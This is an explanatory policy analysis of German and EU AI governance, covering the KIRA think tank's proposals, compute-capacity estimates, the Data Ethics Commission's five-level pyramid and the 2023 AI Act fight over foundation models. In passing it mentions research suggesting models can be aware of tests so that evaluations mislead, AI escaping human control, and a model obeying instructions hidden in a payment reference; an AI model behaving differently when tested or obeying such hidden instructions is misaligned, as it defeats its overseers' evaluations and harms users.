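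Fox and Leicht wanted the institute to be a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. They thought an ordinary authority or a university institute would be too slow and couldn't compete for good staff. In the lobby register, KIRA also asks for an exemption from the rule that bars publicly funded bodies from paying their staff better than federal employees, and for eventual access to classified information. For the budget, Fox and Leicht pointed to Britain, which expected to spend about €60 million a year on its institute.

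They had several reasons for wanting a German institute at all:

- Germany can't count on its allies to share what they learn about dangerous models, especially when the findings mainly concern the allies' own interests.
- Even a generous ally needs someone in the German government who can understand the findings and act on them.
- The EU's AI Office has no mandate for national security.
- AI companies may be more open with an adviser than with a regulator. The same argument speaks against giving the job to the Bundesnetzagentur.

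The second reason is the most convincing, because it holds regardless of what the United States and Britain do. The last is weaker than it looks, because a company that cooperates voluntarily can also stop, whereas the AI Office can demand access to models. Fox and Leicht also credit the British institute with helping to make Britain the third most important power in AI policy. Britain might have had that standing anyway, since it hosted the first AI safety summit and is home to Google DeepMind.

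The narrow mandate also has a drawback. Fox and Leicht explicitly exclude the general social effects of AI, and they don't mention loss of control. An institute on their model could study an AI system that escapes human control only if officials agreed to treat such an escape as a threat to national security. This restriction may be reasonable if it helps get a new body approved quickly, and the British institute had just changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security".

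Germany now has a national institute. KIRA was one of several groups that called for it, along with DFKI and researchers who had written an open letter, so how much KIRA contributed is again uncertain.

### How many chips Germany needs

In September 2025 the digital ministry was consulting on a national strategy for data centres. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) sent it *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, a study of how much computing capacity Germany needs for AI, and published a revised version in October. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich, chairs the council of experts that assesses the German economy for the government, and her position gave the study more weight than KIRA's name alone would have.

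Companies need AI chips to train models and to run them for users. Germany has less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Fox and colleagues expected its share to fall sharply. They measured capacity in equivalents of the H100 chip. The newer cluster in Tübingen has 120 of these chips, the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich has the equivalent of about 24,000, and the largest American system in their comparison, in Memphis, had about 275,000.

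They estimated that by the end of 2028 Germany would need about 4.3 million H100 equivalents to run models and train industry-specific ones. They then described three strategies. At low ambition, data centres in Germany would cover 20 percent of this need and foreign cloud services the rest. At medium ambition, they would cover 80 percent. At high ambition, Germany would add enough capacity to train and run its own frontier models.

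| Ambition | H100 equivalents | Share of world capacity | Power | Federal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 850,000 | 0.4% | 0.8 GW | low tens of billions of euros |
| Medium | 3.4 million | 1.5% | 3.4 GW | mid tens of billions |
| High | 6 million | 2.7% | 5.9 GW | low hundreds of billions |

Fox and colleagues calculated that all the projects they knew of would bring Germany to at most 225,000, about a quarter of what even the low strategy requires. Whichever strategy the government chose, they wanted at least 200,000 in "sovereign" data centres, which they defined as those located in Germany or the EU and run by a German or European operator. These would serve sensitive uses such as power grids. They acknowledged that the exact number needed was hard to determine.

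The gap may be smaller than Fox and colleagues thought. Euro Security's *BITKOM* (2025) reports that Bitkom, the German digital industry association, put the AI capacity of German data centres at 530 megawatts in 2025 and expected 2,020 megawatts by 2030. Fox and colleagues allow about one kilowatt per H100, so the 2025 capacity would already be enough to power half a million of them. Some of that power probably goes to older chips that do less work per watt, and the study's sources don't cover every small data centre. But if Bitkom's forecast is about right, Germany will pass 0.8 gigawatts around 2027 without a major change of policy, though it would still fall far short of the medium strategy.

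The power grid is an obstacle to the higher targets. Fox and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that connecting a new data centre takes up to seven years in Germany, compared with one to three in the United States. A project that applied when the study came out might therefore not be connected until 2032. Fox and colleagues propose special zones where a project counts as approved unless the authority objects within three to six months, and data centres with their own power plants. The government has been more cautious. BMDS's *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* aims to at least double the country's total data-centre capacity by 2030. By Bitkom's figures, doubling would give about 6 gigawatts for all purposes, roughly what the high strategy needs for AI alone by 2028.

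Leitmotiv, another participant in the consultation, doubted that more data centres would help much. Its *Die Rechenzentrumsstrategie sollte sich die Schaffung von wettbewerbsfähiger Rechenleistung* (2025) points out that Germany already has more data-centre capacity than any other EU country but is only average at digitalisation, and argues that the government should try to make computing cheaper. Fox and colleagues partly agree, warning that Germany could end up with expensive, underused data centres if it doesn't also have the companies and skilled people to use them. They also recommend cheaper electricity for data centres.

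They argue for high ambition because it is uncertain how much AI will matter. If it matters about as much as the internet, Germany could get by with the cheaper strategies. If it matters as much as the Industrial Revolution, or more, a country without its own frontier models could fall behind permanently. The high-ambition strategy brings growth and sovereignty in every case they consider, though possibly at a high cost. But they only consider cases in which the strategy works. The comparison should also include the possibility that Germany spends a few hundred billion euros and ends up with a model that nobody prefers to the American ones.

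### Europe 2031

Fox (2025), in *The EU's Apply AI Strategy*, still thought Europe could build frontier AI if countries pooled their resources, and called the EU's plans "far too timid". Eight months later he co-wrote *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario according to which Europe is unlikely to still be able to compete in large language models. It follows two fictional characters who live through Europe's decline. Fox's seven co-authors include the writer Tom Chivers, as well as Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos of the Arq Foundation, which paid for the website and translation. They all took part in a personal capacity, so this isn't a KIRA publication, but Leicht's advice "heavily shaped" the plot and Privitera gave feedback.

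The story begins with real events in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a good model that seems to have cost very little, and Europeans conclude that computing power hardly matters. The events from August 2026 onwards are invented. Germany and France propose that critical public services should use only European AI. When a powerful open-source model sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, the organisations that switched to European AI early have weaker defences and pay the ransoms. In 2029 the United States runs short of computing power and rations access to frontier AI by country, which halves what most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. In 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making chips, and Europe has no good options left.

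The argument behind the plot is that Europe needs leverage more than self-sufficiency. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) recommends:

- massive investment in data centres, energy and semiconductors, in partnership with American providers
- a coalition with other middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea
- labour markets that make it easier for firms to adopt AI while protecting the workers it displaces
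- more support for robotics and industrial AI
- a positive vision of what AI could do for society

A story like this can make a danger vivid, but it's weak evidence that the danger is likely. If a plot has five turns, each with a 60 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about an 8 percent chance of happening. Fox and his co-authors say that the story isn't a prediction and that the exact events don't matter, which is fair because Europe could lose influence in many other ways. The story also follows a Europe that ignores their advice, so it can't show that the advice would work.

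The scenario's starting position is less controversial. Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 80 percent. CFG's *The Geopolitics of AGI* gives similar figures of about 5 and 75 percent, but Juijn worked on both, so it isn't an independent check.

The main criticism is that the partnership with American providers could deepen the dependence the scenario warns about. The European Commission has raised this problem with the "sovereign" cloud services that American companies offer in Europe, objecting that these services would still be subject to foreign laws and could be degraded or interrupted (quoted in Science Business, *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, make a broader case against EU policy that also applies here. They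 argue that even successful European AI companies send money upstream to American laboratories and cloud providers, which are both their suppliers and their competitors, and that paying for more data centres and start-ups doesn't change this. They also object to treating the course of AI as a force of nature that Europe can only adapt to.

The scenario partly answers this objection. It recommends partnerships only if they keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. Its ransomware episode is meant to show that switching to weaker European products has dangers too. A coalition would also give Europe more leverage in negotiations.

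The guarantee is the weak point, because in the scenario the United States cuts Europe's access in 2029 to keep the computing power for itself, and it's hard to see why a contract would stop it. Under the definition in Fox's study from the previous year, a data centre in Germany isn't sovereign if its operator is American. The study's idea of a sovereign minimum for the most sensitive uses answers the criticism better than the guarantee does. With that minimum, Europe could rent most of its computing power from American companies and still keep hospitals and power grids running if they cut it off.

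### A strategy for Europe

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) followed three months later with a detailed plan. It warns that AI could expose Europeans to cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control, and that even if the world avoids these dangers, the wealth and power AI creates will by default end up outside Europe. Schnitzer convened the project and Privitera was its editorial lead. The expert council also includes the economist and Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and Yoshua Bengio. Fox co-wrote the strategy and, at a Berlin workshop described in AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), presented it as the answer to the earlier scenario.

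The contributors to the strategy took part in a personal capacity and, according to its account of how it was developed, don't necessarily endorse all of it. Privitera settled disagreements and has final responsibility for the content. The project took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. Some industry experts commented on drafts but had no vote or veto.

Its most striking target is for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). That would be about three times Europe's present share, and the world total is growing fast. The percentages in the German study from 2025 imply a world total of around 220 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028. Fifteen percent of that would be 33 million, which would need more than 30 gigawatts, over five times as much as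 the high strategy for Germany. The total will presumably be larger by 2030. If grid connections take up to seven years in Germany, most of this capacity will have to go elsewhere in Europe or have its own power supply.

The strategy is more sober about frontier models. According to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026), it estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, and it doesn't call for a European ChatGPT. In 2025, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera thought a German attempt might take a special fund in the low hundreds of billions. The two sums cover different things, but the newer one makes it much harder to argue that European frontier models are sensible insurance.

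The strategy leaves out many subjects that its authors call urgent, including military AI, education, the environment and how to distribute the gains from AI. The last omission is serious. The June scenario had warned that many voters already dislike AI and won't accept years of disruption just to avoid something worse. A government that tripled Europe's share of computing power would have to explain to those voters how they would benefit.

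### From regulation to competitiveness

KIRA's priorities have changed a good deal since it started. It added the AI Act to its list of lobbying projects on 11 April 2024 (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *AI Act*, 2026), a national AI security institute on 26 March 2025 (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *AI Security Institute*, 2026), and computing capacity on 13 February 2026 (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität*, 2026). Its early demands concerned what AI companies must do, its work on the institute concerned what the German state can understand, and its later work is mostly about what Germany and Europe can build or buy.

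Safety has become a smaller part of the argument. The study on computing capacity has a section on protecting data centres from sabotage and theft, which is AI security, but very little on how models behave. It also recommends applying the AI Act with as little bureaucracy as possible to help companies adopt AI.

KIRA probably turned to sovereignty partly because the political agenda had changed. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, which ended the campaign over it, and the German government that took office in 2025 had promised to make the country an "AI nation". Think tanks that want a hearing tend to work on what ministers are already discussing. KIRA's people haven't given up their original concerns, though. Europe 2031, which Fox co-wrote, says that advanced AI could in the worst case lead to human extinction, and it strongly supports the code of practice that Privitera worked on. It focuses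 on sovereignty on the grounds that a weak Europe can't do anything about these risks.

KIRA is probably right that Europe needs some leverage before it can demand safer models from American companies. But a government can also use leverage to get cheaper access, more chips or better terms for its car industry, and in the scenario Europe is short of all three. KIRA would then have to persuade ministers to use some of their leverage to demand safer models.

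## The Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag inquiry into AI, 2018–2020

KIRA wanted the EU to place duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. A few years earlier, German policymakers had instead started from the idea that the rules for an AI system should depend on what people use it for and how much harm it could do in that use. Two expert bodies worked on this between 2018 and 2020. The federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission, which reported in October 2019. The Bundestag set up an inquiry, the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported a year later.

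### Who sat on the two commissions

CDU, CSU and SPD promised a data ethics commission in their coalition treaty of early 2018, partly because they hoped that settling the ethical questions would speed up digitalisation. The interior and justice ministries picked the 16 members. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist in Cologne, led the group. The other members included Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI; Dieter Kempf, president of the Federation of German Industries; and Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department. Klaus Müller, who now runs the Bundesnetzagentur, was a member as head of the consumer federation vzbv.

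Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein and a member of the Data Ethics Commission, recalls in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020) that few members had much training in ethics and that lawyers were the largest group. The members worked unpaid and met for at least two days a month on top of their jobs. According to Hansen, people in such debates agree very quickly on abstract principles and discover their differences only when they look at the details, so the members worked through concrete scenarios. They adopted all 75 recommendations by consensus.

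The Bundestag uses Enquete commissions to study complicated subjects before it legislates. The one on AI had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, whereas the Data Ethics Commission had no members of parliament. The Enquete commission held 94 meetings and produced a report of about 800 pages. Its members attached 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to those opinions, according to INPUT Consulting, which edited a selection of extracts. René Röspel, who spoke for the SPD members, said the commission had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled (Röspel (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*). There were probably so many dissents because half the members belonged to parties that would soon compete in an election.

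### Five levels of criticality

The government had asked the Data Ethics Commission about algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The members treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system because it raises much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. For example, a simple formula can reject a loan applicant as unfairly as a neural network can.

The commission also distinguished three degrees of automation. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants. If an employee considers the score along with other information, the decision is "algorithm-based". If the employee formally decides but has little room to depart from the score, it is "algorithm-driven". If the software rejects the applicant by itself, it is "algorithm-determined". The commission wanted better protection for applicants in all three cases, because a score can matter almost as much when an employee formally decides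 as when the software does.

The Data Ethics Commission (2019) then proposed ranking systems by their "criticality", which combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends on factors such as how complex the decision is, what part the software plays in it and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The operator can also matter, so a small lender and a credit agency that scores most of the country could run identical software and be ranked at different levels.

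The commission drew the result as a pyramid with five levels. Each level adds to the measures below it.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none or negligible | nothing beyond the quality rules for any product |
| 2 | some | labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, later checks and audits |
| 3 | regular or significant | possibly a licence before use |
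| 4 | serious | possibly a live interface for constant supervision, and publication of the data, the decision model and the weight of each factor |
| 5 | untenable | a complete or partial ban |

The commission's example for level 1 was the software in a drinks machine. An online shop that raises its prices when demand rises is on level 2 because such pricing could conceal discrimination, and the shop would have to publish a risk assessment. If the shop sets a different price for each customer based on a personal profile, it reaches the level of significant harm, according to Fortune (2019), and might need a licence. The two pricing programs may be nearly the same. The commission's example for the top of the pyramid was certain autonomous weapons.

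The AI Act's four classes look similar to the commission's, but the Act is less strict in the middle classes. Companies can check most high-risk systems themselves, without a licence, and supervisors get no live interface. The Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover the commission's example of something to ban. The biggest difference is how systems are classified. The Act mostly uses lists of purposes, which makes it easier for a company to find out which rules apply to it, while the commission wanted lawmakers to write general criteria and apply them to all systems.

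The criteria would have worked better for the bank chatbot from the first section, which may face only light rules under the AI Act. The Data Ethics Commission counted damage to people's assets as a harm, so a chatbot that can move money would have reached at least level 2, and the bank would have had to publish a risk assessment.

### What the critics said

The industry association Bitkom thought the commission treated algorithms as dangerous in themselves. In its *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), Bitkom referred several times to the commission's example of a harmless system, a drinks machine, and asked whether everything more dangerous than that needs supervision.

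Some of this criticism is unfair. The commission put the drinks machine on level 1 because it needs no special rules. Bitkom also complained that the commission seemed to ignore how likely harm was, although likelihood is one of the two parts of its definition of criticality. Other objections were stronger. Nobody could say exactly where "significant" harm ends and "serious" harm begins, yet a company whose software was classed as "serious" might have to give the authorities a permanent connection to it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that mostly welcomed the proposals, also found parts of them "blurry" and expected several of the thousands of existing systems to fall between the levels.

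Bitkom's best point was that an algorithm should be compared with what it would replace. If loan officers wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants and the software wrongly rejects 6 percent, then each month spent waiting for a licence also does harm. The recommendations include no clear way to count that harm. Bitkom proposed permitting plainly harmless uses, banning plainly unacceptable ones and allowing the rest if companies take adequate precautions. This is simpler but still vague, because almost every difficult case would fall into the middle category, and someone would still have to decide which precautions are adequate.

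### From Berlin to the AI Act

The Data Ethics Commission wanted its scheme to become an EU regulation. Its timing was good because Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the European Commission, had promised to propose rules on AI early in her term. Four months after the German report, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cited the German call for five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. It used the scheme to show that member states were developing their own ideas and that the single market could fragment if the EU did nothing, not as a model to copy.

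The European Commission's first plan, its White Paper on AI, was also much simpler than the German one. According to the think tank cep, it proposed binding requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary ones for everything else. The German government replied that it wanted somewhat finer gradations. The draft AI Act of April 2021 did have more classes, including one for banned uses. German influence is a plausible reason, particularly as Nemitz worked for the European Commission and Wendehorst co-wrote a response to the White Paper. But others had similar ideas. Canada was already grading the algorithms its government used, and Bitkom preferred the Canadian approach.

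Two years after the report, the consumer federation checked what had become of ten of the recommendations. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) is a partisan source, since vzbv had helped to write the recommendations, but it goes through them one by one:

- The draft Act had graded rules, but vzbv thought the bans and the high-risk class were far too narrow. They left out systems that insurers use as "lie detectors", for example.
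- It required labels for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes.
- It required developers to document their training data and methods, but nobody had to publish a risk assessment.
- It gave people no right to an individual explanation of a decision. The final Act does, for some high-risk uses.
- The German government had done nothing to create a national centre of competence that would help the existing supervisors with technical questions.

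vzbv hoped that whichever authority Germany chose to supervise the AI Act would take on the work of that centre. Müller, as head of the Bundesnetzagentur, therefore now runs the authority that comes closest to the centre he helped to propose in 2019. The "hybrid" division of supervision also follows the commission's advice to rely mainly on existing sectoral authorities.

### What the Enquete Commission added

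The Enquete Commission split into project groups on areas including the economy, the state, health, work and the media. Its interim summaries are more positive about AI than the Data Ethics Commission's report. In *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the group on the economy discussed support for start-ups, sandboxes for trying out ideas quickly, ambitious "moonshot" projects and shared pools of good data. A minority objected that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good.

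The group on work, education and research doubted that detailed rules were possible, because AI was developing too fast and had too many different uses. It wanted the law to concentrate on essential conditions and leave the details to others. *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020) reports that only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020, so lawmakers would have been writing detailed rules for uses that most firms had never tried.

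On consumer protection, the full commission largely agreed with the Data Ethics Commission. vzbv found many matching recommendations in the final report, for instance on transparency and quality requirements for AI systems. Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a "Mammutwerk" (mammoth work) and a lasting reference. This was a kinder verdict than it gave the Data Ethics Commission, perhaps because an 800-page report with 71 dissents was less likely to lead to regulation.

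The Enquete Commission also finished late. It reported eight months after the European Commission published its White Paper and seven weeks after the governing parties put a motion on that paper before the Bundestag in September 2020. In March 2020, the Greens had argued that the government should act on the inquiry's recommendations as they appeared, because others would settle matters while it waited for the final report (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020).

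### Why they regulated uses

In 2019 it made sense to regulate how AI was used. A company usually built or bought a system for one purpose, such as sorting applications or spotting tumours, so its use and its abilities were more or less the same. Hansen gives the example of a spam filter. Most people don't understand how theirs works, but they can use it safely if it moves suspicious emails to a folder they can check. On this view, a system's safety depends on the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures, not just the algorithm.

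The government's questions began with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, a subject that lawyers, data protection officers and consumer advocates know well. The government's AI strategy of November 2018 concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve particular problems.

Neither commission's plan of work had an obvious place for general or superhuman AI. The Enquete Commission divided its subject by area of use. The Data Ethics Commission's 40 recommendations on algorithmic systems don't mention such AI. They come closest in rejecting the idea of an "electronic person", which would make a highly autonomous system itself liable for damage. The members called this "ethically indefensible" if it rests on a supposed equivalence between humans and machines. They wanted the operator to pay, so a bank that uses software to check creditworthiness should be at least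 as liable as if an employee had done the check. This rule is sensible and would also apply to a chatbot, but it only determines who pays after something has gone wrong.

Many German computer experts at the time would have found the subject far-fetched. The opening speaker at a 2019 conference of FIfF, an association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, said that a machine always acts as its programmer specifies. Large language models soon made this claim hard to defend. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, while the Enquete Commission was finishing its report. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple code, although nobody had programmed it for each task separately.

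The pyramid has two problems with such a model. First, the use no longer shows what the system can do. A drinks company could put a language model into its machines to recommend a lemonade, which is surely a level 1 use, but the same model might be able to help someone write malware. Second, most of the duties fall on the operator. The commission wanted operators of systems at level 2 and above to assess the risks, including the underlying data and the logic of the model, but a bank that rents its model can't do this.

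Bitkom argued in 2020 that developers often build an algorithm for one field, adapt it for another and then combine it with other software in a new context, so nobody can sensibly assign it a risk level in advance. It concluded that lawmakers should regulate less and sector by sector. The same argument could equally support examining the algorithm itself before developers reuse it elsewhere.

The commission's criteria could have been used to assess general-purpose models. A widely used model would rank fairly high on the commission's pyramid because of the number of people affected, the provider's market power and the total harm to society. But the commission's scheme placed no duty on the model's developer that applied regardless of its eventual use. The draft AI Act of 2021 also lacked such a duty, and when the EU tried to add one in 2023, the German government again argued for regulating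 uses.

In 2020 Bitkom wanted Germany to put its limited capacity into developing algorithms rather than controlling them, but its emphasis has since changed. Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) describes artificial general intelligence as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and warns that Germany isn't sufficiently prepared.

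## The German government and the rules for foundation models in the AI Act

Negotiations on the AI Act nearly broke down in November 2023 because Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the usual name at the time for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had ranked AI systems by their use and placed no duties on developers of general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out a year and a half later, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for rules aimed at these developers.

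The German economics ministry (BMWK), led by Robert Habeck of the Greens, worried instead about dependence on American models. Its officials feared that German firms would become mere users of American products, hand over sensitive data and find it hard to switch suppliers. In *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), a briefing for a meeting with companies that April, they noted that 73 percent of large AI models since 2017 came from the United States and 15 percent from China. Private investment in AI in 2022 was $47 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Germany. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that developed its own language models, had €28 million in venture capital, while Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI. The officials thought Germany could still catch up, but not for long. Lenient rules would cost the budget nothing, whereas money for public funding might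 not be available, so the officials advised the ministry's leaders not to bring it up.

### From a near-deal to a walkout

On 24 October 2023, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules for all foundation models. The strictest duties would fall on the most powerful models, most of which came from outside Europe. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), these duties included red-teaming before release and an outside review of the model and its data afterwards. Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, proposed a draft on 5 November.

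Four days later, in one of the Council's technical committees, governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). France and Germany led the resistance. The next day, the Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, Table.Media (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the chance of a deal that day at 10 percent at most.

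The governments of Germany, France and Italy then set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which became public in mid-November. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and the tiered approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

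The mandatory part was fairly small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do, its limits, its intended use, and the results of tests for bias and security. A new authority could help write guidelines and check that developers followed them. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and failed to fix the problem, the EU could set up a sanctions system after a further assessment.

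Under the proposal, a developer would have had to report its security testing on the model card. If the tests had shown that its model obeyed instructions hidden in a payment reference one time in five, nothing in the paper would clearly have required the developer to fix the fault before selling the model to a bank. If the developer had left the result out, someone could have complained to the authority, which would have made the suspicion public, but nobody could have fined the developer during the observation period.

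The proposal mattered because the three countries, which have almost half of the EU's population, could have blocked the law in the Council with the support of one more government. But the Parliament also had to agree, and according to Table.Media it rejected the idea. Its negotiators cancelled a meeting planned for 20 November while they worked out what to do. Researchers and campaign groups also protested, and AI experts wrote to the German government warning of a "historic failure" if foundation models were left out of the Act.

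### Regulate the use or the model?

Volker Wissing, the digital minister, from the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP), made the government's case most clearly. According to minutes of the digital committee published by the Bundestag (2023), he said that nobody could judge how far regulation of the technology itself would reach. He argued that AI was developing so quickly that the EU's rules might soon no longer fit, and that developers might leave.

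He had a point about the state of the science, because in 2023 there was no settled way to test a foundation model for dangerous abilities. The Tübingen research on test awareness suggests that even careful tests can mislead. A law that prescribed particular tests in detail would probably have become outdated. However, this is mainly a reason to keep the details out of the law. A law can require developers to test their models and leave the choice of tests to a document that experts revise more often, which is roughly what the EU ended up doing.

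Rules on use also do little against deliberate misuse, because they mostly constrain people who intend to follow them. A gang that sends phishing emails, for example, will not carry out a risk assessment. The model's developer may be the only party a regulator can reach before the damage happens.

The other side, including KIRA in Berlin, argued that only the developer can properly test and repair a model. This is slightly overstated. When a company publishes a model's internals, outsiders can examine and retrain it, as the researchers in Tübingen do. The developer also can't foresee every use, so a bank still has to test its own chatbot. But when a company offers a model only over the internet, only the developer can repair it.

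The government's other aim was to protect European developers, and here the size of a company does matter. If testing costs €2 million a year, Google would hardly notice, but the same amount would have been 7 percent of all the venture capital that the ministry's officials had recorded for Aleph Alpha as of April 2023. The tiered approach already dealt with this problem, because the expensive duties would have applied to the largest models, so it's odd that the three governments opposed it. Perhaps they expected their own companies to reach the upper tier soon.

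By the ministry's own figures, Germany also had far more to gain from using foundation models than from developing them. The April briefing says that German industry mainly needs applications built on these models. If the models' developers have few duties, the German firms that build on the models have to deal with any faults in them. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in Habeck's ministry, told the committee after the deal that she welcomed the transparency duties because smaller companies may be liable for high-risk products and need information about the models inside them.

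### Aleph Alpha's lobbying

Aleph Alpha had unusually good access to the government for a small company. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counts 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, among others. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. The company's entry that month in the public Lobbyregister (2023) lists the AI Act as a subject of its lobbying.

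LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, in which the company insisted that the EU should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government took the same position that autumn. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral had the decisive influence.

Aleph Alpha's access to the government and the similarity of their arguments are well documented, but the company's influence is harder to establish. In April, before the 12 meetings, the economics ministry was already worried about losing the race. German experts had been grading AI by its use since 2019, the year Aleph Alpha was founded, so the company was telling ministers something many of them already believed. Lobbying might better explain why Germany also opposed stricter duties for the very largest models. In late 2023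 Aleph Alpha announced an investment of more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024), and a company with that much money could hope to build much larger models. But this is a guess about motives, and France had its own reasons for opposing the tiers.

Andrulis was satisfied with the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". He calls earlier drafts "much worse" in MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. Aleph Alpha (2023) was cooler in its official statement, welcoming the deal "moderately" and complaining that undefined legal terms would be hardest on small providers.

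### The December compromise

After a final round of about 36 hours, negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023. It contained the basic duties that now apply to every general-purpose model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

Brantner told the digital committee on 13 December that the German-French-Italian paper had made a very noticeable difference. Two opposition members from the CDU/CSU disagreed. Reinhard Brandl thought the deal left out most of the paper. Thomas Jarzombek called the result the "worst of both worlds", because it allowed some biometric surveillance and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy.

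Brantner was partly right. Providers of ordinary models got lighter obligations than the Parliament had wanted, and they can show compliance through a code of practice. Research and development stayed outside the Act, an exemption the ministry had considered extremely important. But the deal also contained legal duties backed by fines and the two tiers that the three governments had explicitly opposed. Brantner said Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the regulation, only to let smaller providers work with codes of practice. However, the November paper had proposed self-regulation for all foundation models, whatever their size.

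### Where the threshold lies

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

Engineers estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it is trained on. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

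The table applies the formula to two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens and about the same size as a model Meta published in 2024.

| Parameters | Calculation | Training operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 percent of it |
| 405 billion | 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 times as much |

Only the larger model exceeds the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches it at about 111 billion parameters. The amount of training text also matters, so the smaller model would exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

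The threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it measures the computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model can improve by computing for longer before it answers, which does not count as training. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, pointed out in the committee that developers were moving towards smaller models, and suggested classifying models by how much people use them. Brantner replied that other criteria, including the number of users, could also apply, and that the EU could update the criteria without renegotiating the whole law.

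In December 2023, Brantner knew of only two models above the threshold, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The stricter tier therefore covered no European developer at first, as its supporters had intended in October.

### The coalition's internal dispute

In November, the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP) were on the same side of the German dispute. The Green-led economics ministry and the FDP-led justice ministry negotiated the Act together. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry told the committee that the joint paper was the position of the whole government, and Brantner called the cooperation excellent. Habeck had asked for "innovation-friendly regulation" that covered general-purpose AI.

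German politicians split over whether to accept the December deal. Brantner initially viewed it positively and admitted that her ministry had feared worse. Tabea Rößner, the committee's Green chair, wanted the deal because it gave companies legal certainty. Wissing said the same day that he could not judge a text he had not seen. An AfD member reminded the committee that Wissing had earlier said the Act's failure would be less dramatic than getting it wrong. Table.Media (2024) reported that in January, FDP members of the European Parliament rejected the deal and Germany had not yet decided how to vote.

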